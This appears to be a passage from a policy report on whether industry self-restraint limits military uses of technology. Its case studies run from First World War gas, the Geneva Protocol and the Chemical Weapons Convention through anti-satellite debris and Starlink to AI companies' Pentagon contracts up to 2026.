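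### Chemists in the First World War

By 1914 the main European powers had accepted two rules on gas, the 1899 Hague declaration against gas-filled projectiles and a 1907 convention against poison and poisoned weapons. Both came from diplomats, and chemists had no comparable rule of their own.

Fritz Haber directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry in Berlin and had discovered how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. He proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders and letting the wind carry it to the enemy. On 22 April 1915 German troops released about 150 tonnes of chlorine near Ypres in Belgium. The 1899 declaration covered only projectiles, so Germany could claim that using cylinders complied with it, but it was harder to claim compliance with the ban on poison. The chemist Otto Hahn told Haber that gas would break the Hague rules. Haber answered that the French had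 already used it and that it would save lives by shortening the war, and Hahn joined the gas troops.

German dye companies had good reason to help, since they already made chlorine and the war had cut them off from their export markets. American chemists were also eager to take part. By the end of May 1917, less than two months after the United States entered the war, its Bureau of Mines had mobilised 118 chemists from 21 university laboratories, three companies and three federal agencies. The astronomer George Ellery Hale, who chaired the National Research Council, called the war "the greatest chance we ever had to advance research in America". By the armistice, the Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland was making 30 tons of mustard gas a day.

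Few scientists objected. The physicist Max Born refused to work on gas for Haber. Hermann Staudinger, a German chemist in Zurich, criticised gas warfare in print, and Haber accused him of harming Germany. Clara Immerwahr, a chemist and Haber's wife, killed herself ten days after the attack at Ypres. There is little evidence about her motives, though later writers have often called her death a protest. No organisation supported these people, and the armies had plenty of other chemists.

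By the usual estimates, gas caused about 1.3 million casualties in the war, including about 90,000 deaths, or roughly one per cent of all the soldiers killed. More than half of the gas deaths were Russian, and the Russian figures are especially uncertain.

### American chemists against the Geneva Protocol

In 1922 the US Senate voted 72 to 0 for a naval treaty that also banned gas. The treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines, but according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026), it gave more legitimacy to the League of Nations' work on chemical warfare. At Geneva in 1925 the American delegation proposed a ban on trade in chemical weapons, but other delegates replied that this would be unfair to states that could not make their own. The conference instead adopted a protocol against using gas or bacteria in war. States could still make and store both, and the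 protocol did not provide for inspections.

American chemists opposed even this ban. In August 1925, more than a thousand members of the American Chemical Society met in Los Angeles and called it a "menace to humanity" and to the country's safety (Auckland Star, *Poison in War*, 1925). They argued that giving up gas meant going back to "the old butchery" and that ratification would hamper defence research.

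At least 500 of the society's members had served in the wartime Chemical Warfare Service, the part of the US Army responsible for gas. Peace threatened the service's existence, and its chief, General Amos Fries, organised much of the opposition. *U.S. Ratification Failure*, an online history, lists the chemical industry and several veterans' groups among his allies. The veterans' support is the most surprising, since many had been through gas attacks.

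Opponents of the protocol had some evidence for their argument that gas was humane. According to a reference article from EBSCO, they often said that 25 per cent of soldiers hit by artillery shells died, but only 3 per cent of gas casualties. Estimates for the whole war put the death rate for gas at about 7 per cent, still well below the figure for shells. However, both rates are for soldiers, most of whom had masks by the later years of the war, so they are a poor guide to what gas dropped from aircraft would do to a city.

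The opponents also had time to organise. The Senate had approved the 1922 treaty within seven weeks of its signing, but did not debate the protocol until December 1926, almost 18 months after the Geneva conference. The White House had not asked the War Department or the Navy to support the protocol publicly, although both were inclined to favour it. Its supporters withdrew it after a day of debate because they expected to lose. A treaty history published by NTI, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, attributes the failure to lobbying by the Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry.

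The demand for gas therefore came from one small branch of the military whose only purpose was gas warfare, and from the scientists and companies that worked with it, rather than from the military as a whole. Yuri Ovchinnikov later played a similar part in the Soviet germ-weapons programme.

According to *U.S. Chemical Warfare Service*, Fries exaggerated the danger of gas in speeches and articles when lobbying for his service, and so unintentionally increased public demand for limits on it. The industry's campaign for tariffs had done the same. American presidents observed the protocol even though the Senate had not approved it, and *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare* notes that the US military acquired no chemical weapons between 1922 and 1937.

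The profession followed the government's change of policy. The American Chemical Society reversed its position in September 1970, after President Nixon had asked the Senate to ratify the protocol, and the United States finally ratified it in 1975.

### Why gas was hardly used in the Second World War

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. Germany murdered civilians with gas on a vast scale in its death camps. The main armies in Europe all had gas, but they did not use it against each other in battle. Historians usually give four reasons: deterrence, a lack of preparation, military habit and stigma.

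Ethiopia and China, the victims of gas attacks, could not retaliate in kind, which supports the deterrence explanation. In 1943 President Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies used it first, which was also a threat to retaliate. The possibility that the Allies had nerve agents also deterred Germany, although the Allies had none. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the company IG Farben, had discovered the nerve agent tabun in 1936 while looking for insecticides, and the company reported it to the army, as German law required. When Hitler asked about nerve agents in 1943, the company's expert Otto Ambros told him that the Allies could probably make them too.

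Deterrence is a less convincing explanation for restraint in the summer of 1940. British commanders planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on the beaches, although Germany could have retaliated against British cities. The plan also suggests that stigma would not have restrained Britain if its survival had been at stake. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using gas on Germany and dismissed moral objections. The chiefs advised against it because they doubted that gas would be decisive and expected retaliation.

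Lack of preparation mattered most at the start of the war, when stocks were small. Gas was also poorly suited to the fast-moving campaigns of 1940, because it contaminates ground that an attacker wants to cross and the German army relied on horses, which are hard to protect. This fits well with Jeffrey Legro's argument about military habit, since officers who planned for rapid advances had little use for a trench-warfare weapon.

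The best explanation for why neither side used chemical weapons in Europe is probably lack of preparation in the first year or two, and deterrence from 1942 onwards, when both sides had large stocks. Stigma may have contributed to that lack of preparation, but it is easiest to see in American restraint towards Japanese troops in the Pacific. Restraint by chemists explains almost nothing, because they went on developing better weapons throughout.

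### Dow Chemical and napalm

During the Vietnam War, protesters pressed Dow Chemical to stop supplying the U.S. military with napalm, a jellied fuel that sticks to whatever it burns. Dow began making a new version, napalm B, at its plant in Torrance, California, in 1965. According to The Pop History Dig, a history website, the work needed only a small crew to mix three ingredients, and one of the first protests against the company took place in May 1966.

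Napalm made up about half of one per cent of Dow's $1.6 billion in annual sales, or $8 million, according to Time's *Dow Drops Napalm*. The Pop History Dig cites an estimate of no more than $5 million in any year. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was a similar share of its revenue in early 2026, but Anthropic refused its customer's terms and Dow did not, so the size of the contract cannot explain either decision.

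Protesters picketed Dow's annual meetings, obstructed its campus recruiters and organised a boycott of its other products. The directors reconsidered the napalm contract but decided there was "no other choice but to continue", as Dow put it in a public statement. The statement quoted letters from soldiers, including a Medal of Honor holder who was thankful for napalm. In May 1968 a student group and a committee of clergy arranged a lecture to the board on what napalm does to people. The board then voted to renew the contract, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm (1967-1969)*.

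Dow stopped making napalm in 1969 because it lost the bidding for the next contract to American Electric, a much less well-known company in California. Dow publicized the change so little that students at Notre Dame University locked up one of its recruiters months after production had ended.

According to another EBSCO article, the other manufacturers of napalm B eventually stopped because of protests and bad publicity, while Dow continued. The armed forces could still get napalm because it was easy to make, and a little-known company had less to fear from a boycott than one that sold household goods. If every company had refused, the government could have tried to compel production, as it did with the herbicide Agent Orange.

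The protests therefore embarrassed the companies that sold napalm, but napalm remained easy to buy. Chemical companies learned from the protests that a military product could damage their reputation even if it made up a very small part of their business.

### Why the industry came to want a ban

Iraq's use of gas against Iran in the 1980s created a similar problem for many more companies. Iraq had bought precursors, the chemicals used to make a weapon, from Western suppliers. Many precursors also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes as well as in making mustard gas.

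In 1985 some governments began to coordinate their export controls through what became the Australia Group. Its members agreed on lists of chemicals and were expected to refuse export licences if a buyer might use the chemicals for weapons, as Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40* describes. Governments also gave companies warning lists of chemicals not yet controlled by law and relied on the companies to turn away suspicious customers.

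This voluntary screening had the same weakness that DNA suppliers later faced, because a buyer needed only one careless or dishonest seller. In 1989 it emerged that the West German company Imhausen-Chemie had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Vrije Universiteit Brussel and GRIP's *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (1991), the proceedings of a conference held after the scandal, treats the case as evidence that national and international export controls were needed. A company that refused such orders lost the sale and could still have its reputation damaged when a competitor accepted them, so it had reason to want a rule that bound everyone.

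A few companies also applied their limits to their own government. In 1990 Occidental Chemical and Mobay, an American subsidiary of the German company Bayer, refused to sell the US Army thionyl chloride for new nerve-gas weapons because company policy ruled out sales for that purpose. The Army considered compelling them to sell, but in June, before it had to decide, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing chemical weapons. The refusal had some force because thionyl chloride, unlike napalm, had few producers. But the government was already losing interest in the weapons, so it is unclear how long the companies could have held out.

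Negotiators in Geneva had been working on a full ban for years. They had to distinguish chemicals useful for weapons from those in normal industrial use, and find a way to inspect factories without exposing trade secrets. In September 1989 the Australian government invited officials and companies to a conference in Canberra. Representatives of companies that produced 95 per cent of the world's chemicals, which had previously disagreed about inspections, pledged to support a ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. Australia's chief industry delegate said the global industry had never made a joint statement "on anything" before. The Indian defence research institute IDSA (2012) judged that support from industry and civil society was critical to many countries' decisions to ratify.

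Trial inspections helped turn this pledge into workable rules. From the late 1980s, governments rehearsed inspections at chemical plants in their own countries, with the companies' cooperation. Inspectors practised checking records, equipment and samples, while managers learned which information they needed to protect. The final treaty allows "managed access", under which a plant can cover equipment or restrict where inspectors go if it shows in another way that it is complying. The conflict between transparency and security that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe was easier to resolve here because most of the secrets were commercial.

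The treaty also made staying outside it expensive. It sorts chemicals into three schedules by danger and commercial use. In April 2000, three years after the treaty took effect, members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals, including thiodiglycol, with countries that had not joined. Members may sell the more widely used Schedule 3 chemicals to those countries only with a guarantee about how the buyer will use them.

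These penalties gave American companies a reason to lobby for ratification. The Chemical Manufacturers Association warned in 1997 that companies could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out of the treaty. That was only about one per cent of the industry's roughly $60 billion in exports, but companies earned almost nothing from poison gas to offset the loss. The Senate approved the treaty days before it took effect. In 1926 the industry had helped to defeat a treaty that offered it no commercial benefit and threatened a military branch it worked with.

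The comparison suggests that commercial interest can decide which side an industry takes, but it is weaker evidence that industry decided the outcome. The Cold War was ending, and Congress had ordered in 1985 that most of the American stockpile be destroyed. Companies were supporting a ban on weapons that the most powerful buyer was ready to give up. If the US Army had still regarded nerve gas as essential, the threat of losing $600 million in exports would probably not have changed its mind.

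### Did Responsible Care change what companies did?

In October 1989, a month after the Canberra conference, the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a voluntary programme on pollution and safety. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so each company had an interest in how the others behaved.

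The association required all its members to adopt Responsible Care. The programme had six codes with more than a hundred management practices, but companies set their own targets and graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check the results. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

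In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether members of the programme cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports that American factories must file on their toxic emissions, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and these members owned about a third of the facilities.

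A pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of food colouring, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and compared this with what it did emit:

relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by their size. A falling score meant the company was improving faster than similar companies. This method prevented a large factory from looking worse than a small one just because it produced more.

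Members started out dirtier than similar non-members, and King and Lenox found no evidence that they improved faster. In their main comparison, members improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years, but the rate of improvement rose after 1990 only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it.

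The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain than the finding of no benefit. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, though that test could detect an effect only in the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other companies, which would make them look dirtier. The study did not cover accidents or worker safety, where the programme might have done more good.

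King and Lenox attribute the result to free-riding. A company could improve its reputation by joining, whether or not it cleaned up its factories. They contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulating body for American nuclear plants that can report an operator to the government regulator. After one such report, the regulator ordered a plant to shut down. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes usually rely on outside pressure and impartial checks. By then a government report had credited the research with helping to improve Responsible Care.

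Responsible Care failed to produce a measurable benefit even though no army was asking companies to break its codes. This failure also qualifies the idea that norms last when industry gains from them. The whole industry stood to gain from a better reputation, but a company could share in that gain without reducing its own pollution. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, companies have to declare certain chemicals and admit inspectors, and national laws punish those that cheat. An AI developer that signs a joint safety pledge without outside checks is in a position closer to that of a company under Responsible Care than one under the Convention.

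### The convention's record

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate, has 193 member states. On 7 July 2023 it announced that all declared stockpiles had been destroyed, as ASNO's *Celebrating 32 Years of Australia's Commitment to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* records. The stockpiles had totalled about 72,000 tonnes, most of it Russian and American. One of the largest acts of disarmament in history therefore involved a technology that Vaynman and Tristan Volpe class as hard to distinguish but narrowly used.

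Syria shows the limits of relying on declarations. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. Its air force later used chlorine, which Syria did not have to declare because it has so many civilian uses. The OPCW (2026) found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder near a hospital at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people whom investigators could name. An earlier OPCW investigation concluded that another helicopter dropped two cylinders on apartment buildings in Douma, killing 43 people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*.

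President Bashar al-Assad's government denied such attacks and kept the investigators out. After Assad fled in December 2024, a new government gave them full access. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets (Associated Press 2026). In August they verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first chemical weapons that the OPCW had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014 (Ibrahim 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). In early November they identified what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Syria's envoy to the OPCW told Arms Control Today that he did not expect the country's declaration ever to be completely accurate (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

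The evidence from Ukraine mostly concerns tear gas, which police may use but the convention bans in war. In 2024 the OPCW confirmed that the tear gas CS was present in Ukraine but did not say who had used it. In November 2026 it released the results of a Ukrainian investigation that it had assisted, the first to link the gas to Russian forces. The investigation examined an attack in September 2024 and drew on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel of a grenade falling on Ukrainian soldiers (Meduza, *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports*, 2026). Ukraine made the attribution, but the OPCW said that the country's handling of the evidence met OPCW standards (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First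 World War, but Russia denies this.

Industry's cooperation does least to control chlorine and tear gas. A state can buy chlorine to purify water and tear gas for its police, so suppliers see no suspicious orders to refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked better against nerve agents and mustard gas, which need precursors that companies and inspectors can track.

Russia's envoy says that the video evidence was fabricated and accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals itself. Russia has not argued that armies should be free to use tear gas. Ukraine counts about 14,000 incidents since the full-scale invasion and says some 3,000 of them left soldiers needing medical attention. If that count is even roughly right, Russian forces routinely break the rule while their government continues to endorse it.

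## Space: whether visible damage protects a norm

Investigators needed years to attribute the chlorine attacks in Syria, but a government that destroys a satellite would find it much harder to hide, because other countries can detect the launch and track the fragments. The fragments also endanger everyone's satellites, including the attacker's. If visible damage protects a norm, limits on making debris in orbit should be among the most likely to last. They have held fairly well, but mostly where they restrict actions that armed forces could easily do without.

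### The copper needles of Project West Ford

In the late 1950s, American planners feared that nuclear explosions would disrupt the ionosphere, the layer of the upper atmosphere that reflects long-distance radio signals. Two engineers proposed a substitute, a belt of several hundred million copper needles about 3,600 kilometres up. The Air Force funded a test, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran as Project West Ford.

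Astronomers worried that the belt would scatter light and radio waves into their telescopes. *'Setting Fire to the Last Forest'* (Barentine, 2025) recounts that many of them worried less about the first test than about the larger belts that might follow. In April 1960 a committee of the Space Science Board, which advised the government, confidentially recommended ending the project. The board's chairman, Lloyd Berkner, pressed the members to give way. He expected the military to go ahead regardless and thought astronomers would have more influence if they cooperated. By June the committee had reversed its position.

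Astronomers won some concessions by cooperating. In 1961 a change to the rocket meant it could no longer reach the planned orbit, and the Air Force proposed another where the needles might stay up for more than 20 years instead of about seven. A committee of astronomers urged the Air Force to wait for a rocket that could reach the shorter-lived orbit, and it waited. In August, three days after Britain's Royal Astronomical Society protested to President Kennedy's science adviser, the White House promised to plan no more launches until scientists had evaluated the first one. The International Astronomical Union went further and appealed to governments not to launch at all until it was "beyond doubt" that astronomy would suffer no damage.

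The United States launched the needles in October anyway, but they failed to disperse. By the second attempt, in May 1963, the union's committee had dropped its opposition. This time the belt formed and relayed radio signals, and astronomers found no harm to their work. The Air Force never built a full system because communications satellites had made it unnecessary.

The public knew about the needles only because the government had announced them. An editorial in *Science* pointed out that probably nobody would have detected a secret launch. It contrasted West Ford with nuclear explosions that the United States had set off in space in 1958 without announcing them.

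The protests had their most lasting effect on international law. In March 1962 American diplomats rejected the idea that a country must consult others or get their approval before acting in space. By the end of 1963 the United States had accepted a UN declaration that included a limited duty to consult. That duty became Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which requires a state to hold "appropriate international consultations" before any planned activity that it has reason to believe would cause "potentially harmful interference" with other countries' peaceful use of space. Barentine traces this duty partly to the astronomers' objections.

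Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty does not let countries veto each other's space activities, and the state planning an activity is the first to judge whether it might be harmful. Legal scholars have called the wording vague. The article did not stop China from destroying a satellite in 2007 without announcing the test beforehand.

### Voluntary rules on debris

The space agencies wrote more detailed rules. In 1993 the agencies of Europe, the United States, Japan and Russia founded the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, which nine others, including China's and India's, later joined. The committee published guidelines in 2002. In 2007 the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space adopted a similar set, which the General Assembly endorsed. Neither set is legally binding.

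ESA (2026), the European Space Agency's annual report on debris, groups the usual measures under four aims:

- Operators should release as little debris as possible during normal operations.
- They should prevent break-ups, for example by making sure that leftover fuel and batteries cannot explode.
- They should clear dead satellites and rocket stages from the busiest orbits. In low orbits, the limit is 25 years after the end of a mission.
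- They should avoid collisions.

The second aim covers deliberate destruction. Operators should avoid it, but if they consider it necessary, they should do it low enough for the fragments to fall quickly. This exception gives a military some room to test a weapon while claiming to follow the guidelines.

Operators comply best when compliance requires little effort. Of the satellites under a tonne that have finished their missions in low orbit since 2020, between 86 and 99 per cent were in orbits from which they would fall on their own within 25 years. Among heavier satellites, only 57 per cent were due to come down in time. Among satellites that have to manoeuvre to meet the 25-year limit, the share that succeeded ranged from 5 to 85 per cent over the past decade, though it has been rising. ESA considers compliance too low to keep the orbits usable in the long run, and in 2023 it cut the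 limit for its own projects to five years.

### Four destroyed satellites

Four countries have destroyed their own satellites with missiles launched from Earth. China's 2007 test was by far the most damaging of the recent tests.

| | Altitude | Tracked fragments | How long they lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China, January 2007** | 865 km | About 3,500 | More than 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later |
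| **United States, February 2008** | About 250 km | About 175 | All have come down, most of them within weeks |
| **India, March 2019** | Just under 300 km | About 130 | Most came down within months |
| **Russia, November 2021** | About 480 km | More than 1,800 | Re-entries peaked in 2022 |

The altitude and debris count for the Chinese test come from *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), a fact sheet by Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that tracks space weapons. Payload, a space industry publication, reported that no debris from the American interception remained in orbit. ESA (2025) described how debris re-entries peaked and then declined after the Russian test.

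Altitude matters because even the thin air in low orbit slows a fragment down. A fragment in a circular orbit loses height at a rate of about

Bρ√(μa)

where B is the drag on the fragment relative to its mass, ρ is the density of the air, a is the distance from the Earth's centre, and μ is a constant for the Earth's gravity. Of these, only ρ changes much between the altitudes in the table. In a standard model of the upper atmosphere, the air is about 75 times thinner at 480 kilometres than at 250, and about 10,000 times thinner at 865.

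For example, a light fragment with a B of 0.1 square metres per kilogram would at first lose about 30 kilometres of altitude a day at 250 kilometres, about 400 metres a day at 480 kilometres, and only 3 metres a day, or about a kilometre a year, at 865 kilometres. Actual rates vary because the atmosphere swells when the Sun is active. A collision also throws some pieces into higher orbits, so even a low test can leave a few fragments up for longer.

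In April 2026, Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* put the total from all four countries' tests at 6,904 catalogued fragments, of which 2,773 were still in orbit. The Chinese test probably produced about nine-tenths of those still in orbit.

Governments have defended their tests by denying that the debris was dangerous. American officials said they destroyed a falling spy satellite in 2008 to protect people from its toxic fuel. India said it chose a low altitude so that the fragments would soon fall. Both could claim the exception in the guidelines. Russia's foreign ministry declared its debris harmless, although the seven people on the International Space Station had to take shelter. NASA said the test put Russia's own cosmonauts at risk.

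These governments could not have expected to avoid detection, but being caught did not cost them what they had learned from the tests.

China has carried out about ten known or suspected anti-satellite tests since 2007 without leaving lasting debris, mostly by aiming at ballistic missiles or at no known target. This restraint did not stop it from developing the weapon. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* reports that the missile used in 2007 evolved into an operational system for attacking satellites in low orbit.

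### What the American pledge gave up

In April 2022, five months after the Russian test, the United States pledged not to conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". A direct-ascent missile flies from Earth to its target without entering orbit. The State Department called the pledge "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022).

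The United States had opposed a space weapons treaty proposed by Russia and China but had not offered an alternative. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* describes how the United States and its allies stopped trying to define which objects were weapons and began to identify irresponsible behaviour. This partly avoids the problem Vaynman and Volpe found in space technology, that military and civilian systems are hard to tell apart. A satellite with a robotic arm could repair another satellite or wreck it, but a new cloud of fragments is visible without an inspection.

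In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. By January 2025, 37 other countries had made the pledge, including Canada, Japan, Germany, Britain and France, but none of them had ever destroyed a satellite. According to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, 54 companies had signed a statement supporting the pledge.

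The US military gave up very little under the pledge on ASAT testing. SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) reports the foundation's statement that the pledge formalised what had been implicit policy since 2008. The Pentagon strongly supported the pledge. In July 2021, months before the Russian test, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had told the armed forces to limit long-lived debris, since they depend on satellites themselves.

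The pledge also leaves the United States free to develop these missiles, use them in a war, and, as Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out, test them against simulated targets. "We're not disarming," a defender of the pledge said in *Tracking Developments in Counterspace Weapons*, a discussion at CSIS, a Washington think tank.

The Federation of American Scientists' August 2026 essay *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* explains why the armed forces could do without tests that create debris. The debris threatens the satellites of the testing country and its allies. Everyone knows who is responsible, so the test isolates that country politically. Rivals already know from its missile defence systems what it can do. A satellite's predictable path makes it easier to hit than a missile, so a successful missile interception is good evidence that the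 weapon would work against a satellite.

### Interceptors in orbit

The same overlap with missile defence now puts pressure on the norm. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile shield, later named Golden Dome, that would include space-based interceptors. These are satellites designed to ram ballistic missiles while their engines are still burning (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*). Trump put the cost of the whole shield at $175 billion, while other estimates range from $161 billion to $542 billion (Raju, 2026, *Space security governance*, in the SIPRI yearbook).

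Secure World Foundation (2025) noted that the interceptors could also attack satellites. The pledge does not cover them, because they would strike from orbit instead of flying up from Earth. Their intended targets are missiles, so the Pentagon could build and test them without breaking the pledge.

China appears to be working on something similar. *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (Trevithick, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that a Chinese satellite had fired a weapon at a missile launched from Earth in October 2026. The report relied on anonymous sources, and it was unclear whether the test had worked. Two of the sources said American officials also saw the technology as a threat to US satellites.

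As of October 2026, the United States had not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008, but the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* pointed out that this restraint had never been written into statute. A president could withdraw the pledge with another announcement, and it is unclear whether the Trump administration considers itself bound by it. In 2025, only the United States and Israel voted against the annual UN resolution on preventing an arms race in space. The American delegation objected to the resolution's reference to the Russian and Chinese draft treaty.

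At UN talks on space security in July 2026, delegates had the same disagreement about scope. Some wanted a ban on destructive tests, possibly a binding one. Others thought a rule about testing was too narrow because it ignored development, deployment and use. The Federation of American Scientists essay recommends widening the ban to all tests that create debris, including those by weapons already in orbit. The United States would find that ban harder to observe, because the Pentagon may want to test its new interceptors in ways that leave debris.

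### Starlink and Starshield

SpaceX, the American rocket and satellite company, limited the military use of its Starlink internet service. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian forces relied on Starlink for communications and also used it to guide drones. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, where Starlink did not work. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused a request to switch it on there, and later said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that Starlink was never meant to be a weapon and that the company had taken steps to limit its use for controlling drones.

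SpaceX could enforce this limit because it ran the satellites and decided where the terminals worked. AI developers may not have that kind of remote control over models on military networks. SpaceX also had a strong bargaining position, because Ukraine had no comparable service to switch to. But the limit was never complete, and Ukrainian forces kept using Starlink with some of their drones.

SpaceX sold the Pentagon a version without this limit. It announced Starshield, a satellite service for governments, in December 2022. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, and that September the US Space Force awarded SpaceX its first Starshield contract, worth up to $70 million. Musk said that Starlink should remain a civilian network, while the US government would own Starshield and the Defense Department would control it.

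SpaceX narrowed its limit to one product and sold the military another, so the Pentagon did not need a rival supplier. An AI company could similarly keep a strict policy for its public model and sell the armed forces a separate model.

The power to cut off a customer can also serve purposes other than safety. Raju cites reports from 2025 that the United States might use Ukraine's access to Starlink as a bargaining chip in talks over minerals. This dependence is one reason European governments have become keener to build their own systems.

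### When self-inflicted damage deters

A government that makes debris bears only part of the damage. Let G be what it gains from a test, H the total harm from the debris, s its own share of that harm, and P the political cost. The test is worthwhile if

G > sH + P

Suppose that the gain from a test (G) is 20, the total harm (H) is 100 and the penalty for visible damage (P) is 5. A country that bears half the harm loses 55 and should refrain, but one that bears a tenth loses only 15 and gains from the test. This helps explain why the United States, which relies heavily on satellites, was the first to make the pledge. It also suggests that visibility raises P, while self-harm depends on how much the country has in orbit.

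The usefulness explanation fits the American pledge and the fate of West Ford, since the Air Force got its test over the astronomers' objections and lost interest when a better alternative appeared. It less easily explains why Russia carried out a destructive test in 2021, if such tests are worth so little and Russia already had other ways to test the weapon. Russian officers may have valued a demonstration more than outside experts think they should have.

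China stopped leaving debris after 2007, years before the American pledge, perhaps because of stigma or perhaps because it had learned what it needed from one successful hit. Governments' excuses are better evidence of stigma, since none has openly claimed a right to fill orbits with debris. No war between countries with destructive anti-satellite weapons has yet tested this stigma. In war, armed forces have so far used only non-destructive methods against satellites, such as jamming, which are often more practical anyway.

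The supplier's bargaining position explains little about the tests, because governments used their own missiles, but it explains the Starlink case much better. Ukraine had to accept limits from a company it could not replace, while the Pentagon had the money to obtain a service under its own control.

Most breaches of an AI company's limits would be harder to see than debris and would mainly harm people other than those responsible. If a ministry used a model for mass surveillance, outsiders would have no debris to track, and the ministry itself might suffer no damage. The closest parallel to debris is an autonomous weapon that endangers the troops who use it, because an army has its own reasons to limit such a weapon.

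## AI companies' limits on military use, 2018 to 2026

Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all restricted the military use of their AI. By 2026 the first three had dropped their original limits, and Anthropic had offered to give up all but two of its own. Each time, the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, so these cases are evidence of how well a company's limits work when its rivals will supply the military without them.

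### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone video using machine learning. Google joined as a subcontractor, and most of its staff learned of the work only in early 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. In June the company told staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until 2019.

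That month Pichai also published AI principles in which Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Staff had asked for a broader promise, but the principles let Google keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In October 2018 Google cited the principles when it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, but in 2022 it won a share of the replacement contract.

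Project Maven continued without Google. By 2019 Palantir had taken over much of the work, and Microsoft, Amazon and the defence start-up Anduril also won parts of it. The project grew from labelling video into the Maven Smart System, a platform that helps officers choose targets. Google's departure may have delayed the Pentagon, but other companies built the system instead. Palantir later added Anthropic's Claude to the platform (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

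Google kept its pledge on its website for more than six years. It removed the pledge in February 2025, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Two Google executives wrote at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

Competition and persuasion are more likely causes of this change than coercion. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all accepted some defence work by then, so Google's restraint no longer kept good models from the Pentagon, and defence work had become less unusual in the industry. Coercion is a poor explanation because the Pentagon had not yet threatened to exclude an AI company and did not require "any lawful use" language until eleven months after the change.

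In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The company said it was proud to be part of a "broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). After Google decided in 2018 to leave Project Maven, other companies took its place. By the time of the 2026 deal its rivals had already signed with the Pentagon, and Google could cite this in its defense.

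### OpenAI, Meta and xAI

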